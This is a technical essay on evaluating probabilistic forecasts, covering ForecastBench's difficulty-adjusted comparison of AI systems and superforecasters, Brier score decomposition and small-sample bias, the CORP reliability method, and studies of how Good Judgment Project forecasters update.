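Comparing forecasters is hardest when they have no questions in common. ForecastBench's superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that they share no questions with the latest AI models. The benchmark therefore estimates how difficult each question was and subtracts that estimate from the Brier score. To limit how much AI systems can choose their questions, it lists only those that answered at least 95% of them, and it treats missing answers as forecasts of 50%.

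Half of the questions come from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The difficulty of each of these "market questions" is the Brier score of the site's own forecast (the "market price") on the day the forecasts were due. The adjusted score is therefore a relative score, with the market as the crowd.

The other half are "dataset questions", generated automatically from sources such as economic statistics. Most have no market price, so the benchmark estimates difficulty from the scores themselves. Its model, known as *two-way fixed effects*, treats the score of forecaster $i$ on question $j$ as

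$$BS_{ij} = a_i + d_j + \text{noise},$$

where $a_i$ describes the forecaster and $d_j$ the question. Suppose an older AI model averages 0.15 on the questions that superforecasters answered and 0.20 on a later set. The later set looks harder by 0.05, so a new model that scores 0.17 on it gets credit for 0.12 on the superforecasters' questions.

This assumes that a question that is harder for one forecaster is equally harder for all, and that the older model's ability hasn't changed. But an AI model's knowledge goes out of date. If its scores worsen as a result, later questions look harder than they are, and newer models get too much credit. ForecastBench reduces this problem by leaving models out of the difficulty estimates once their training data is more than a year old (Dominus, 2026, *The Copier Line*).

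In the institute's simulations, which Dominus also reports, rankings by difficulty-adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the forecasters' true order, compared with 0.81 for Peer scores and 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores.

On market questions, the adjustment assumes that a forecaster's lead over the market doesn't depend on how hard the question is. Dominus tested this on 423,396 forecasts and found that the lead does depend on difficulty. When the market's Brier score was one point worse, the average forecaster's was only about 0.67 points worse. The average forecaster did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%. This makes sense because a price of 3% leaves little room for improvement if the event doesn't happen.

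A forecaster who happened to get more of the uncertain questions could therefore have an unfair advantage. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions barely changed their adjusted score, from −0.0173 to −0.0179 on the half scale.

### Superforecasters and AI systems in 2026

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. Several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters over both kinds of question. The best came from Cassi AI, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. A test for a difference in accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, which is far from statistically significant. On a preliminary leaderboard that uses only dataset questions, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters.

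Cassi's system also became the first to rank above them on market questions. The table gives Dominus's figures for 11 August, together with the Brier Index. (The Forecasting Research Institute has since accepted that its claim that the index is strictly proper was an error.)

| Market questions | Adjusted score (half scale) | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | −0.0220 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | −0.0173 | 75.6 |
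| Market price on the due date | 0 | 72.3 |
| Copying the price shown to forecasters | +0.0076 | 70.9 |

The 95% intervals for the top two entries mostly overlap, running from −0.0403 to −0.0055 for Cassi's system and from −0.0354 to −0.0016 for the superforecasters. The superforecasters' score is based on only 57 resolved market questions.

Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The adjusted scores in this test use the market price on the due date, although Dominus describes it as the price the forecasters saw. The forecasters saw a price from ten days earlier, so the test was harder than the description suggests.

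AI models often copied the market price. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. ForecastBench also runs its own set of models with and without the price. Their median Brier Index on market questions was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored higher if they had copied the price exactly.

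Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute hasn't established whether the top systems make their own forecasts or mostly process market prices. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the answer. The superforecasters saw market prices too. Cassi's system also scored much better than it would have by copying those prices, so copying alone can't explain its result.

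Good Judgment also complains that the benchmark compares constantly improving AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute agrees that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The superforecasters' published Brier Index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and adjusted score stayed the same. It fell because the index adds the average difficulty of all the market questions back in before converting the score, and later questions were harder.

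A contest on shared questions avoids these problems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a Metaculus tournament between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, a negligible margin (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20 points. The 2026 result agrees with ForecastBench's finding of parity and doesn't depend on an estimate of question difficulty. But when Wilson ranked individual people and AI systems together, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten.

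## Calibration and resolution measured in tournament records

Murphy's formula can show whether a tournament's winner had better resolution or better calibration, but only if each probability was forecast in many cases. Tournament forecasters use dozens of different probabilities on a limited number of questions, so analysts have to group similar forecasts into bins. Wide bins combine forecasts that differ considerably, but narrowing them leaves too few cases in each.

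### What wide bins hide

Suppose a forecaster says 70% on ten questions, seven of which resolve "yes", and 90% on another ten, nine of which do. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated and score 0.15 on the half scale. If an analyst puts all twenty in one bin and treats them as forecasts of 80%, the miscalibration is still zero, because 16 of the 20 events happened. But Murphy's three terms now add up to 0.16, because using one bin leaves out the forecaster's success in separating the two groups.

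Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (2008), show that two further terms make up the difference:

$$BS = \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution} + \text{miscalibration} + V - 2C .$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the forecasts and $C$ is their covariance with the outcomes, both measured within the bins. In the example both are 0.01, so the score is $0.16 + 0.01 - 0.02 = 0.15$. Stephenson and colleagues suggest counting both terms as part of resolution, which makes resolution depend less on the width of the bins. They tried this on 4,928 forecasts of whether the surface of the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than usual. The forecasts scored 0.19 on the half scale, but Murphy's three terms added up to 0.25 with a single bin, and the extra terms were still substantial with five bins.

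Wide bins can also hide miscalibration. If nine of the 70% events had happened and only seven of the 90% events, the bin would look the same. But the 70% forecasts would be 20 percentage points too low and the 90% forecasts 20 points too high, for a true miscalibration of 0.04. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, with enough data to know each bin's true frequency, binning can lower the apparent calibration error but not raise it. Tournaments never have that much data, and small samples usually make the apparent error too high.

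### Why calibrated forecasters look miscalibrated

A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 70% on ten independent questions has a 27% chance of being right on exactly seven. Any other number leaves a gap between the forecast and the fraction correct, which counts as miscalibration. Gaps in different bins can't cancel because the formula squares them. For $n$ independent questions with a true probability of $p$, the expected squared gap is $p(1-p)/n$, which here is 0.021 on the half scale.

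Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, calculate the result for a calibrated forecaster whose probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With $K$ equal bins and $N$ questions, the expected miscalibration is almost exactly

$$\frac{K}{6N} .$$

With an average of ten questions per bin, that is 0.017 on the half scale, which equals the true miscalibration of a forecaster who is 13 percentage points off on every question. With 100 questions per bin, it falls to 0.0017, equivalent to an error of 4 percentage points.

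Luck inflates resolution too. Sorting 100 coin tosses at random into ten equal groups gives an expected resolution of 0.0225, although the sorting contains no information. The Brier score has no such bias, because the errors in its three terms cancel when combined. A low score on a small sample is therefore easier to interpret than a claim about which term produced it.

### Correcting the bias

Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, show that the standard formula overestimates miscalibration and underestimates uncertainty, and can err in either direction on resolution. They prove that no formula can remove the bias completely, but offer one that reduces it. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, restates the correction. From the miscalibration it subtracts an estimate of what luck would produce,

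$$\sum_k w_k\,\frac{\bar o_k(1-\bar o_k)}{n_k-1} ,$$

where $n_k$ is the number of cases in group $k$ and the other symbols are the same as in Murphy's formula.

The forecaster in the earlier example gave an 80% chance to ten events, seven of which happened, and a 20% chance to ten others, one of which happened. The table gives half-scale values.

| Twenty forecasts | Uncertainty | Resolution | Miscalibration | Score |
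|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | 0.240 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.160 |
| Ferro and Fricker's correction | 0.253 | 0.086 | −0.007 | 0.160 |
| Siegert's limited correction | 0.248 | 0.088 | 0 | 0.160 |

The corrected miscalibration is negative, although true miscalibration can't be below zero. The negative value means that the ten-point gaps in both groups are smaller than luck alone would typically produce. The corrected uncertainty is also impossible because it is above 0.25, the maximum of $p(1-p)$. Siegert avoids both problems by limiting the correction so that every term stays within its possible range.

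Bröcker concludes in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) that the standard formula overstates what recalibration could achieve. By that formula, recalibration improves these forecasts' score from 0.16 to 0.15. But after allowing for luck in groups of ten, the recalibrated forecasts would score about 0.18 on new questions, so the forecaster should keep the original probabilities.

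Luck also inflates the miscalibration term of the log score. *A Decision-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Likelihood Ratio Methods* (2026), a paper on DNA evidence, quotes Bröcker's result that luck adds about $K/2N$ to this term for $N$ forecasts in $K$ groups. For twenty forecasts in two groups, that is 0.05, more than the 0.032 measured for these forecasts.

The estimate is still imprecise after the bias is removed. Siegert simulated 100 sets of 250 forecasts, with about 42 in each of six groups and a true miscalibration of 0.034 on the half scale. On average, the standard formula overestimated miscalibration by 0.003 and the corrected formula underestimated it by 0.001. But the estimates from individual sets had a standard deviation of 0.012 with or without the correction. Even ten years of daily temperature forecasts for Dresden gave a corrected miscalibration of 0.0004 with a standard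 error of about the same size.

### Letting the outcomes choose the bins

The number of bins is usually arbitrary, and changing it can greatly alter a reliability diagram. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) plotted 92 days of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, and got drastically different diagrams with 9, 10 and 11 bins. Their alternative, CORP, assumes only that events do not become less common as the forecast probability rises.

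The method sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and starts with each distinct forecast as its own group. It merges any group that has a higher frequency than the next one up with that next group, and repeats this until the frequencies no longer fall from one group to the next. The table shows the result for eight questions.

| Forecast | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
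| Did it happen? | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Frequency after merging | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The "yes" at 20% and the "no" at 30% break the rule, so they merge into a group with a frequency of 50%. The "no" at 40% has a frequency of 0%, which is lower than the group's, so it joins them and the frequency falls to 33%. The merged frequencies serve as the recalibrated forecasts. On the half scale the original forecasts score 0.200, the recalibrated ones 0.146 and the base rate 0.250, so the miscalibration is 0.054 and the resolution 0.104. Miscalibration minus resolution plus the base rate's score always equals the original score exactly, and none of the three terms is ever negative. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* recommends plotting miscalibration and resolution against each other for every entrant in a contest, with parallel lines marking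 equal scores.

In Niamey, a leading European weather model scored 0.266 on the half scale, worse than the 0.244 for stating the base rate. Under CORP, its miscalibration was 0.066 and its resolution was 0.044. A statistically corrected version of the model scored 0.232, with much lower miscalibration (0.018) but also lower resolution (0.030). A purely statistical forecast did best, at 0.206, mainly because it had the highest resolution (0.056).

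Because CORP assumes a rising calibration curve, it can miss useful information in forecasts that are consistently wrong. Yates's Analyst B, whose forecasts always pointed the wrong way, gets the maximum resolution score under Murphy's formula and zero under CORP, although the forecasts would be useful if reversed.

CORP also doesn't remove the small-sample bias. Its miscalibration term can't be negative, so chance usually gives even a calibrated forecaster a positive value. Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore draw a band around the diagonal to show how far from it a calibrated forecaster's curve would typically be. They assume the cases are independent or at least interchangeable.

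Chatterjee and Barber avoid the bias in another way. They sort the forecasts, multiply each error by the error on the next higher forecast, and average the products. A calibrated forecaster's errors on two independent questions are unrelated, so the expected result is zero. For the eight questions above it is −0.095, which is no evidence of miscalibration. The measure is still noisy, with a standard deviation of about 0.018 for a calibrated forecaster with 100 questions and evenly spread probabilities.

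### When "yes" is only a label

Tournaments also mix topics, and none of these methods accounts for that. One question might ask whether a president will stay in office, and another which of three parties will win an election. "Outcome A" means only that the question writer listed that answer first.

The calibration and resolution terms can change completely depending on which outcome is labelled "yes". Suppose the organiser had asked whether the event would *not* happen in the ten questions that got 20%. The same forecaster would have said 80% to those as well, and nine of them would have resolved "yes". Together with the other ten, that makes twenty forecasts of 80%, of which 16 resolved "yes". The forecaster now looks perfectly calibrated and has no resolution, although the beliefs, events and score are the same.

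Merkle and Hartman deal with this in three steps:

- **Weights.** They carry the ACE average's unequal daily weights into Murphy's formula, so that each group's share and frequency become weighted ones.
- **Dummy outcomes.** The formula needs the same number of outcomes on every question. They add dummies that always get a forecast of 0% and never happen, which leaves the score unchanged.
- **Reshuffling.** They put each question's outcomes in a random order, calculate the terms, repeat this many times and average the results.

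On questions with ordered outcomes, the yes/no forecasts at the boundaries between outcomes share the question's weight and are all reordered in the same way, so that near misses still earn credit.

The table shows what reshuffling does to the twenty yes/no forecasts, without any dummies.

| Labels (half scale) | Uncertainty | Resolution | Miscalibration | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first worded | 0.240 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.160 |
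| Ten questions reversed | 0.160 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
| Average over all reshuffles | 0.238 | 0.086 | 0.008 | 0.160 |

Reshuffling gives an answer that doesn't depend on the wording, but it also changes the meaning of calibration, as Merkle and Hartman acknowledge. The test is now whether outcomes given 80% happen 80% of the time, whatever those outcomes are. This forecaster meets this standard exactly, with 16 right out of 20, so the remaining 0.008 is noise from the shuffling.

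In the original wording, every forecast was ten points too high for "yes". Reshuffling erases that pattern, so it would hide a habit of overestimating change, such as the one Hoga and Lehmann found on Metaculus questions that could close early. Labelling outcomes by whether the status quo continues would keep the habit visible, but Merkle and Hartman point out that questions about quantities often have no obvious status quo.

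### Four systems in ACE

They applied the method to four forecasting systems that each answered the same 76 ACE questions. The questions were open for 118 days on average, which gave 8,968 daily forecasts per system. About 70% of the questions had two outcomes, and none had more than five. They rounded the forecasts to the nearest ten percentage points and reshuffled the labels 100 times. All figures in the table are on the full scale. The uncertainty was 0.769 for every system.

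| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | System 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.353 | 0.320 | 0.333 | 0.349 |
| Score after rounding | 0.359 | 0.321 | 0.334 | 0.351 |
| Resolution | 0.607 | 0.597 | 0.573 | 0.553 |
| Miscalibration | 0.198 | 0.149 | 0.138 | 0.136 |
| Covariance of forecasts and outcomes | 0.387 | 0.472 | 0.508 | 0.442 |
| Excess forecast variance | 0.161 | 0.199 | 0.237 | 0.205 |
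| Overall bias, squared | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

System 1 had the best resolution, the worst calibration and the worst score. Taken literally, this means that it had the best information but assigned the wrong probabilities. Perfect recalibration would improve its score from 0.359 to 0.162 and move it from last place to first.

The size of the miscalibration makes that hard to believe. On a yes/no question, 0.198 on the full scale corresponds to being 31 percentage points off every time, and even System 4's 0.136 corresponds to 26 points. Small groups are a likelier explanation. With five outcomes and shuffled labels, a simple forecast of 80% on one outcome and 20% on another can appear in 20 different arrangements, which spreads the 76 questions over many groups.

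The covariance can serve as a check because it doesn't depend on grouping. If System 1 had been consistently overconfident or underconfident, stretching or shrinking all its forecasts by a constant factor would have improved its score a lot. The published terms imply that the best such adjustment, together with removing the overall bias, would have improved the score by only about 0.008. Nearly all of System 1's measured miscalibration must therefore vary irregularly from group to group, as it would by chance. System 1 also had the lowest covariance of the four, so its lead in resolution may be partly luck.

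Dummy outcomes inflate resolution further. Shuffling spreads the right answers almost evenly over five slots, so uncertainty is close to its maximum of 0.8. Someone who says 50% on every yes/no question scores 0.5 and so has a resolution of about 0.3, just from knowing which three outcomes are dummies. The inflation is similar for every system, so it matters little for comparisons, but a resolution of 0.6 doesn't mean the systems removed three quarters of the real uncertainty.

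Merkle and Hartman also tested how much their choices affected the results. For System 2, rounding to the nearest five points instead of ten raised both resolution and miscalibration by about 0.02, which is more than the gap in miscalibration between Systems 2 and 4. But the differences between Systems 2 and 3 changed by less than 0.01, because the finer bins raised both systems' terms. Rounded probabilities don't always add up to 100%, and the choice of which one to adjust changed the terms by less than 0.005.

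Their 90% interval for System 2's lead in resolution over System 3 runs from 0.003 to 0.050. The interval for the difference in miscalibration runs from −0.009 to 0.038, so even their own figures don't show which of the two was better calibrated. These intervals reflect only the random labels, and would be wider if they also allowed for chance in which 76 questions the organisers asked and how those questions turned out.

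### How many questions a claim needs

The 8,968 daily forecasts in the ACE record share only 76 outcomes, so for calibration the sample size is closer to 76.

Suppose a volunteer answers 100 yes/no questions and gives about 80% on twenty of them. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would have about a 98% chance of being right on 12 to 19 of those twenty, so a record of 60% or 95% in that group is very weak evidence about calibration. Distinguishing 80% from 75% with reasonable confidence takes about 250 independent questions in that group, and distinguishing 80% from 70% takes about 64.

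Checking whether a forecaster is overconfident overall takes less data than checking calibration within each group. An analyst can compare the average probability the forecaster gave to the outcome they favoured with how often that outcome happened. If the average is 80% on 76 yes/no questions, the share of correct answers has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. The analyst could therefore detect overall overconfidence of 15 points, but not of 5.

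In the ACE data, therefore, System 2 had the best average score on these questions, and severe, consistent overconfidence is unlikely in any of the four systems. The data aren't enough to rank the systems by calibration or to conclude that recalibration would have put System 1 first. Adding more forecasters who answered the same 76 questions wouldn't change that, because they would share the same outcomes and much of the same luck.

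## What tournament records show about updating

The Good Judgment Project recorded every forecast its volunteers entered, so its data show how often each person updated, by how much, and how well they scored. Two studies by the project's researchers found that people who updated more often had better scores. But the project used a carry-forward daily average, which favours frequent updaters even if their judgement is no better than anyone else's.

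### Frequent updates and small steps

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) covers 743 people who took part in both of the first two seasons and made at least 30 forecasts. The 199 questions were open for 109 days on average, but people entered only 1.58 forecasts per question. Because people chose their own questions, the researchers standardised the scores by measuring how far each person's score was from the average on the same question.

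Of all the measures, the number of forecasts per question correlated most strongly with this score (−0.49, where a lower score is better). The correlation was −0.30 for both working in a team and time spent deliberating, −0.22 for both intelligence and political knowledge, and −0.17 for training in probability. Forecasters who answered more questions did not have better scores.

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) used all four seasons and examined how often people updated separately from how far they moved their forecasts. The main sample was 515 people who forecast alone, on 481 questions. The researchers split each person's questions at random into two halves, measured the person's habits on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated this 50 times. People were very consistent in how often they updated, with a correlation of 0.98 between the halves,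 compared with 0.75 for accuracy.

The average person made two forecasts per question and changed their estimate by 20 percentage points at a time. The table shows the full-scale Brier scores that the researchers' model predicts for an untrained forecaster who is one standard deviation below or above average on one habit and average on the other two. The predicted score for an untrained forecaster who is average on all three is 0.36.

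| Habit | Below average | Above average |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 0.39 (1.1 forecasts) | 0.33 (2.8 forecasts) |
| Size of the average update | 0.33 (10 points) | 0.39 (31 points) |
| Share of entries that repeat the previous forecast | 0.35 (1%) | 0.37 (37%) |

People who made frequent, small updates averaged 0.292 on the full scale, and those who made rare, large ones averaged 0.432. Better resolution accounts for 0.119 of the gap and better calibration for only 0.021.

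### Fresher forecasts or better judgement

A rough calculation shows how much of this could come from freshness alone. Suppose a question opens at 20%, so that its initial uncertainty is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$, and the uncertainty falls steadily to zero by the closing date. The expected penalty for a standing forecast then grows in proportion to its age. Someone who makes $k$ evenly spaced forecasts, starting on the first day, has an average penalty for staleness of

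$$\frac{0.16}{2k} .$$

This is 0.080 on the half scale with one forecast and 0.027 with three. On the full scale, the person with three forecasts scores 0.107 better, although both people have the same judgement. In Atanasov and colleagues' model, the gap between people who make 1.1 and 2.8 forecasts per question is only 0.06. Real updates aren't evenly spaced and people don't all start on the first day, but the effect of staleness is clearly large enough to explain the whole association.

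The 2015 study describes its averaging in two ways, as a mean over days and as a mean over the forecasts a person entered. Either would favour people who update often. A mean over days penalises them less for stale forecasts. A mean over entries removes that penalty, but their extra forecasts still help them because they come later, when the question is easier.

Scoring only first forecasts avoids both problems. When Mellers and colleagues did this, frequent updaters no longer had an advantage, but accuracy was still strongly linked to the other traits. When they scored only last forecasts, the advantage of frequent updaters grew. Atanasov and colleagues found the same pattern for frequency, but not for the size of updates. The next table shows how the standardised score changes when someone is one standard deviation higher on each habit. Negative numbers mean better accuracy.

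| Forecasts scored | More frequent updates | Larger updates |
|---|---|---|
| Whole question | −0.08 | +0.10 |
| First forecast only | +0.01 | +0.12 |
| Last forecast only | −0.18 | +0.04 |
| First third of the question | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Middle third | −0.09 | +0.09 |
| Final third | −0.12 | 0.00 |

Frequent updaters' first forecasts score the same as other forecasters', but their advantage grows as the question gets older, as it would if the others' forecasts were going stale. Frequent updaters may still have better judgement. If they also start earlier, their first forecasts are harder to get right, so an equal score would understate their ability.

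Atanasov and colleagues therefore also compared individual forecasts, adjusting for when in the question's life each was made and whether it was the person's first, second or later forecast. People who updated more often than the median still did better, by 0.11 standard deviations, or 0.08 after adjusting for the size of their updates. This may reflect better judgement, but it may also reflect better timing if frequent updaters tend to return just after something has happened.

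Lowering forecasts as deadlines approach doesn't seem to explain the link either. About 73% of the questions depended on timing and ended with the status quo, so forecasters could improve their scores on them just by lowering their forecasts as time passed. But frequent updating had almost the same association with accuracy on these questions (−0.053) as on the rest (−0.045). The association for larger updates fell from 0.087 to 0.028 on the rest and was no longer statistically significant, though only 165 people had answered enough of those questions. Small updates may be a weaker sign of skill when the status quo changes.

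### Why small updates are a sign of skill

People who make small updates have better first forecasts, which freshness can't explain. A more likely explanation is that good first forecasts need less correction. If an event is not going to happen, someone who starts at 10% has 10 points to move, while someone who starts at 60% has 60.

Telling people to make smaller updates would be bad advice. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's last forecasts as if each update had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Smaller updates worsened the Brier score by up to 4%, while updates 20% to 30% larger improved it by 0.3%. About 65% of people would have done better with larger updates and 25% with smaller ones.

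The project's randomised training, which took about an hour, provides stronger evidence. Trained people made 12% smaller updates, and their accuracy improved. The researchers attribute 29% of the improvement to the smaller updates, but they randomised only the training, not the size of updates. The training taught people to start from base rates, and better first forecasts would have led to both smaller updates and better scores.

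Update size still helps predict accuracy in newer work on the same tournament. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, used a language model to rate 55,463 written explanations on sixty patterns of reasoning. Forecasters' accuracy in one season was the best predictor of their accuracy in the next, and the explanation ratings predicted it about as well as habits such as update size.

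They also scored individual forecasts against the median of the last 11 people to forecast on the same question, most of whom would have had similar information. Applying that measure to every update would test frequent updaters' judgement without giving them credit for having more recent standing forecasts.

### How much a rational forecaster should move

Economists have a test for whether someone changes their mind too much, which doesn't require knowing what news they saw. It relies on the fact that a well-calibrated forecaster's current forecast is the average of those they might hold next. If the current forecast is $p$ and the next is $p'$, the expected uncertainty after the update is

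$$E[p'(1-p')] = p - E[p'^2] = p(1-p) - E[(p'-p)^2] .$$

On average, then, the squared size of an update equals the amount by which uncertainty falls. Once the answer is known, no uncertainty is left. Adding up all the updates from an opening forecast of $p_0$ gives

$$E\left[\sum_t (p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\right] = p_0(1-p_0) .$$

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) call the sum on the left *movement*. Expected movement also equals the expected half-scale Brier score of an honest, well-calibrated opening forecast.

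Expected movement is 0.25 for a forecast that starts at 50%. If one court ruling settles the question, the forecast jumps by 50 points and movement is $0.5^2 = 0.25$. Early news might instead move the forecast to either 25% or 75%, with equal chances, before the ruling. From 75%, the forecast has a three-in-four chance of rising to 100%, for a total movement of $0.25^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.125$, and a one-in-four chance of falling to zero, for a total of $0.25^2 + 0.75^2 = 0.625$. The average is again 0.25, and the same holds from 25%.

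Someone who keeps switching between 40% and 60% adds 0.04 to their total movement each time, so after seven switches they have exceeded 0.25 without learning anything. Exceeding it on one question still proves little. Augenblick and Rabin show that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% has at most a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.07, which would take 52 such switches.

Low movement on a single question can't be evidence of a mistake. On a question that can close early, a forecast that falls from 50% to zero by one point a day has a total movement of just 0.005. Rare jumps to 100% on similar questions raise the average movement to the expected level.

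### Excess movement in real forecasts

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 Good Judgment Project forecasters and 291 events from 2011 to 2014. Movement was 20% greater than the fall in uncertainty, and 64% of the forecasters had too much movement. Among people who forecast more than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half, so it seems to be a stable habit. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about 5% too much, or 1% after the researchers removed very small trades. An algorithm's win probabilities during baseball games moved 7% too little.

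Overconfidence can produce excess movement even when people never update. Augenblick and Rabin added the outcome to each record as a final belief, and people made only about two forecasts per event, so the step to the outcome makes up much of the data. Suppose someone says 90% once, never updates, and is right 80% of the time. Their average movement is $0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.81 = 0.17$, nearly twice the expected 0.09. This effect can't explain all the excess, because some remained when the researchers left out the outcomes.

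Atanasov and colleagues used the same measure and found that excess movement was associated with large updates, not frequent ones. It averaged 0.074 per question among people whose updates were larger than the median and 0.006 among those whose updates were smaller. Frequent updaters averaged 0.024, and infrequent updaters averaged 0.044.

This is consistent with their finding that most people would have gained from larger updates, because a bad first forecast can lead to both too much movement and too small a correction. Suppose someone opens at 90% on what is really a coin toss, then corrects to 60% and stays there. Their average movement, including the step to the outcome, is 0.35, far above the 0.09 expected from a 90% start. Correcting all the way to 50% would have improved their last forecast but increased their movement to 0.41.

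Experiments suggest another way that forecasters could both overreact and underreact. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, and saw the same pattern in betting and financial markets. A forecaster with this tendency would change their forecast too much on ordinary days and too little when something decisive happened.

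### When more movement goes with worse scores

On 1,374 Metaculus questions that had resolved by March 2023, the community's combined forecast tended to have a worse Brier score when it had moved more during the second half of a question's life. The correlation was 0.26. Some readers wondered whether updating had made the forecasts worse.

Even with perfect updating, forecasts that move more would tend to have worse Brier scores when easy and hard questions are combined. If a well-calibrated forecast stands at 5% halfway through a question, its expected movement from then on is 0.0475. If it stands at 50%, expected movement is 0.25, and the expected Brier score is also worse.

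Luck has the same effect even when questions are equally hard. The forecast that goes from 50% to 75% and then to either 100% or zero is an example. If each of the three forecasts stands for a third of the time, a "yes" answer gives movement of 0.125 and an average half-scale score of 0.104, while a "no" gives 0.625 and 0.271. The forecaster used the available information perfectly in both cases, but the unexpected reversal increased both numbers.

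Subtracting the fall in uncertainty from movement, which gives excess movement, doesn't solve this. In the example, excess movement is −0.125 after a "yes" and +0.375 after a "no". On the Metaculus questions, its correlation with the Brier score was still 0.26. A better test of whether updates help would be to compare each new forecast's score with the score the old forecast would have received over the same remaining days.

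### How AI models update

In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) tested whether AI models respond to news as the Metaculus crowd does. They asked each model to forecast a question as of the day the question was posted, then again with a later news item, and compared the change in the model's forecast with the change in the crowd's. Across 1,613 pairs of questions and news items, the models often changed their forecasts in the right direction but by much too little.

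The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The crowd's change reflects everything that happened between the two dates, while the model was given only one news item, so it could respond perfectly to that item and still appear to underreact. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much stronger systems that matched superforecasters in 2026.

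AI systems can easily update every day, which would nearly eliminate outdated forecasts, but their answers may also vary at random. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* shows that random errors with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ add $2\sigma^2$ to the movement at each step. If a model's errors have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a hundred daily updates add about 0.5, twice the total movement expected from a forecast that starts at 50%. The same noise worsens the average half-scale Brier score by only 0.0025. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the movement test to AI agents, also notes that noise inflates the result.

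### One rule for everyone

All the Good Judgment Project volunteers in these studies worked under the same carry-forward rule, so comparing them can't show how the rule affected their behaviour. They made an average of two forecasts per question, and questions were typically open for almost three months. This fits the idea that the reward for a single update is too small to notice. The volunteers earned no money for accuracy, only leaderboard places and the chance to become superforecasters. The records don't show how often the same people would have returned to a question if the project had scored forecasts at only one moment, or paid for good scores.

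Superforecasters made 5.1 forecasts per question after they were promoted to that status, and their average update was 11 points. But the project had chosen them by a score that favours frequent updaters, so it would have selected such people even if the scoring rule had changed nobody's habits. Promotion also put them in teams with other superforecasters, which may have encouraged them to update more.

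A site that changes its scoring rule could provide better evidence. Metaculus has changed both its scores and its prize rules, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of how often its users updated before and after. That comparison would be hard to interpret if the site's questions and users changed at the same time. Randomly assigning forecasters to different scoring rules would avoid this problem.

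## Experiments on how people and models respond to the scoring rule

In laboratory experiments, researchers can randomly assign people to different scoring rules. They can also set an event's probability, so they know what an honest participant should report. Most of these experiments use the *quadratic scoring rule*, which pays a fixed sum minus a multiple of the Brier score. Honest reports earn the highest expected payment under this rule, but people may also care about risk or think the difference in payment is too small to matter.

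### Shading towards 50%

Suppose a rule pays \$100 minus \$100 times the half-scale Brier score, and a forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance. The last column of the table gives the guaranteed payment that the forecaster would find as good as the uncertain payment from the rule. It assumes that they value money by its square root, a common model of risk aversion in which \$100 is worth only twice as much as \$25.

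| Report | Pay if it happens | Pay if it doesn't | Expected pay | Equally good sure pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | \$96.00 | \$36.00 | \$84.00 | \$81.69 |
| 74% | \$93.24 | \$45.24 | \$83.64 | \$82.27 |
| 70% | \$91.00 | \$51.00 | \$83.00 | \$82.08 |
| 50% | \$75.00 | \$75.00 | \$75.00 | \$75.00 |

This forecaster does best by reporting about 74%, which gives up 36 cents of expected pay for a smaller gap between the good and bad results. In general, if $u'$ is the value of one more dollar, the best report $f$ for a belief $p$ satisfies

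$$\frac{f}{1-f} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{u'(\text{pay if it happens})}{u'(\text{pay if it doesn't})} .$$

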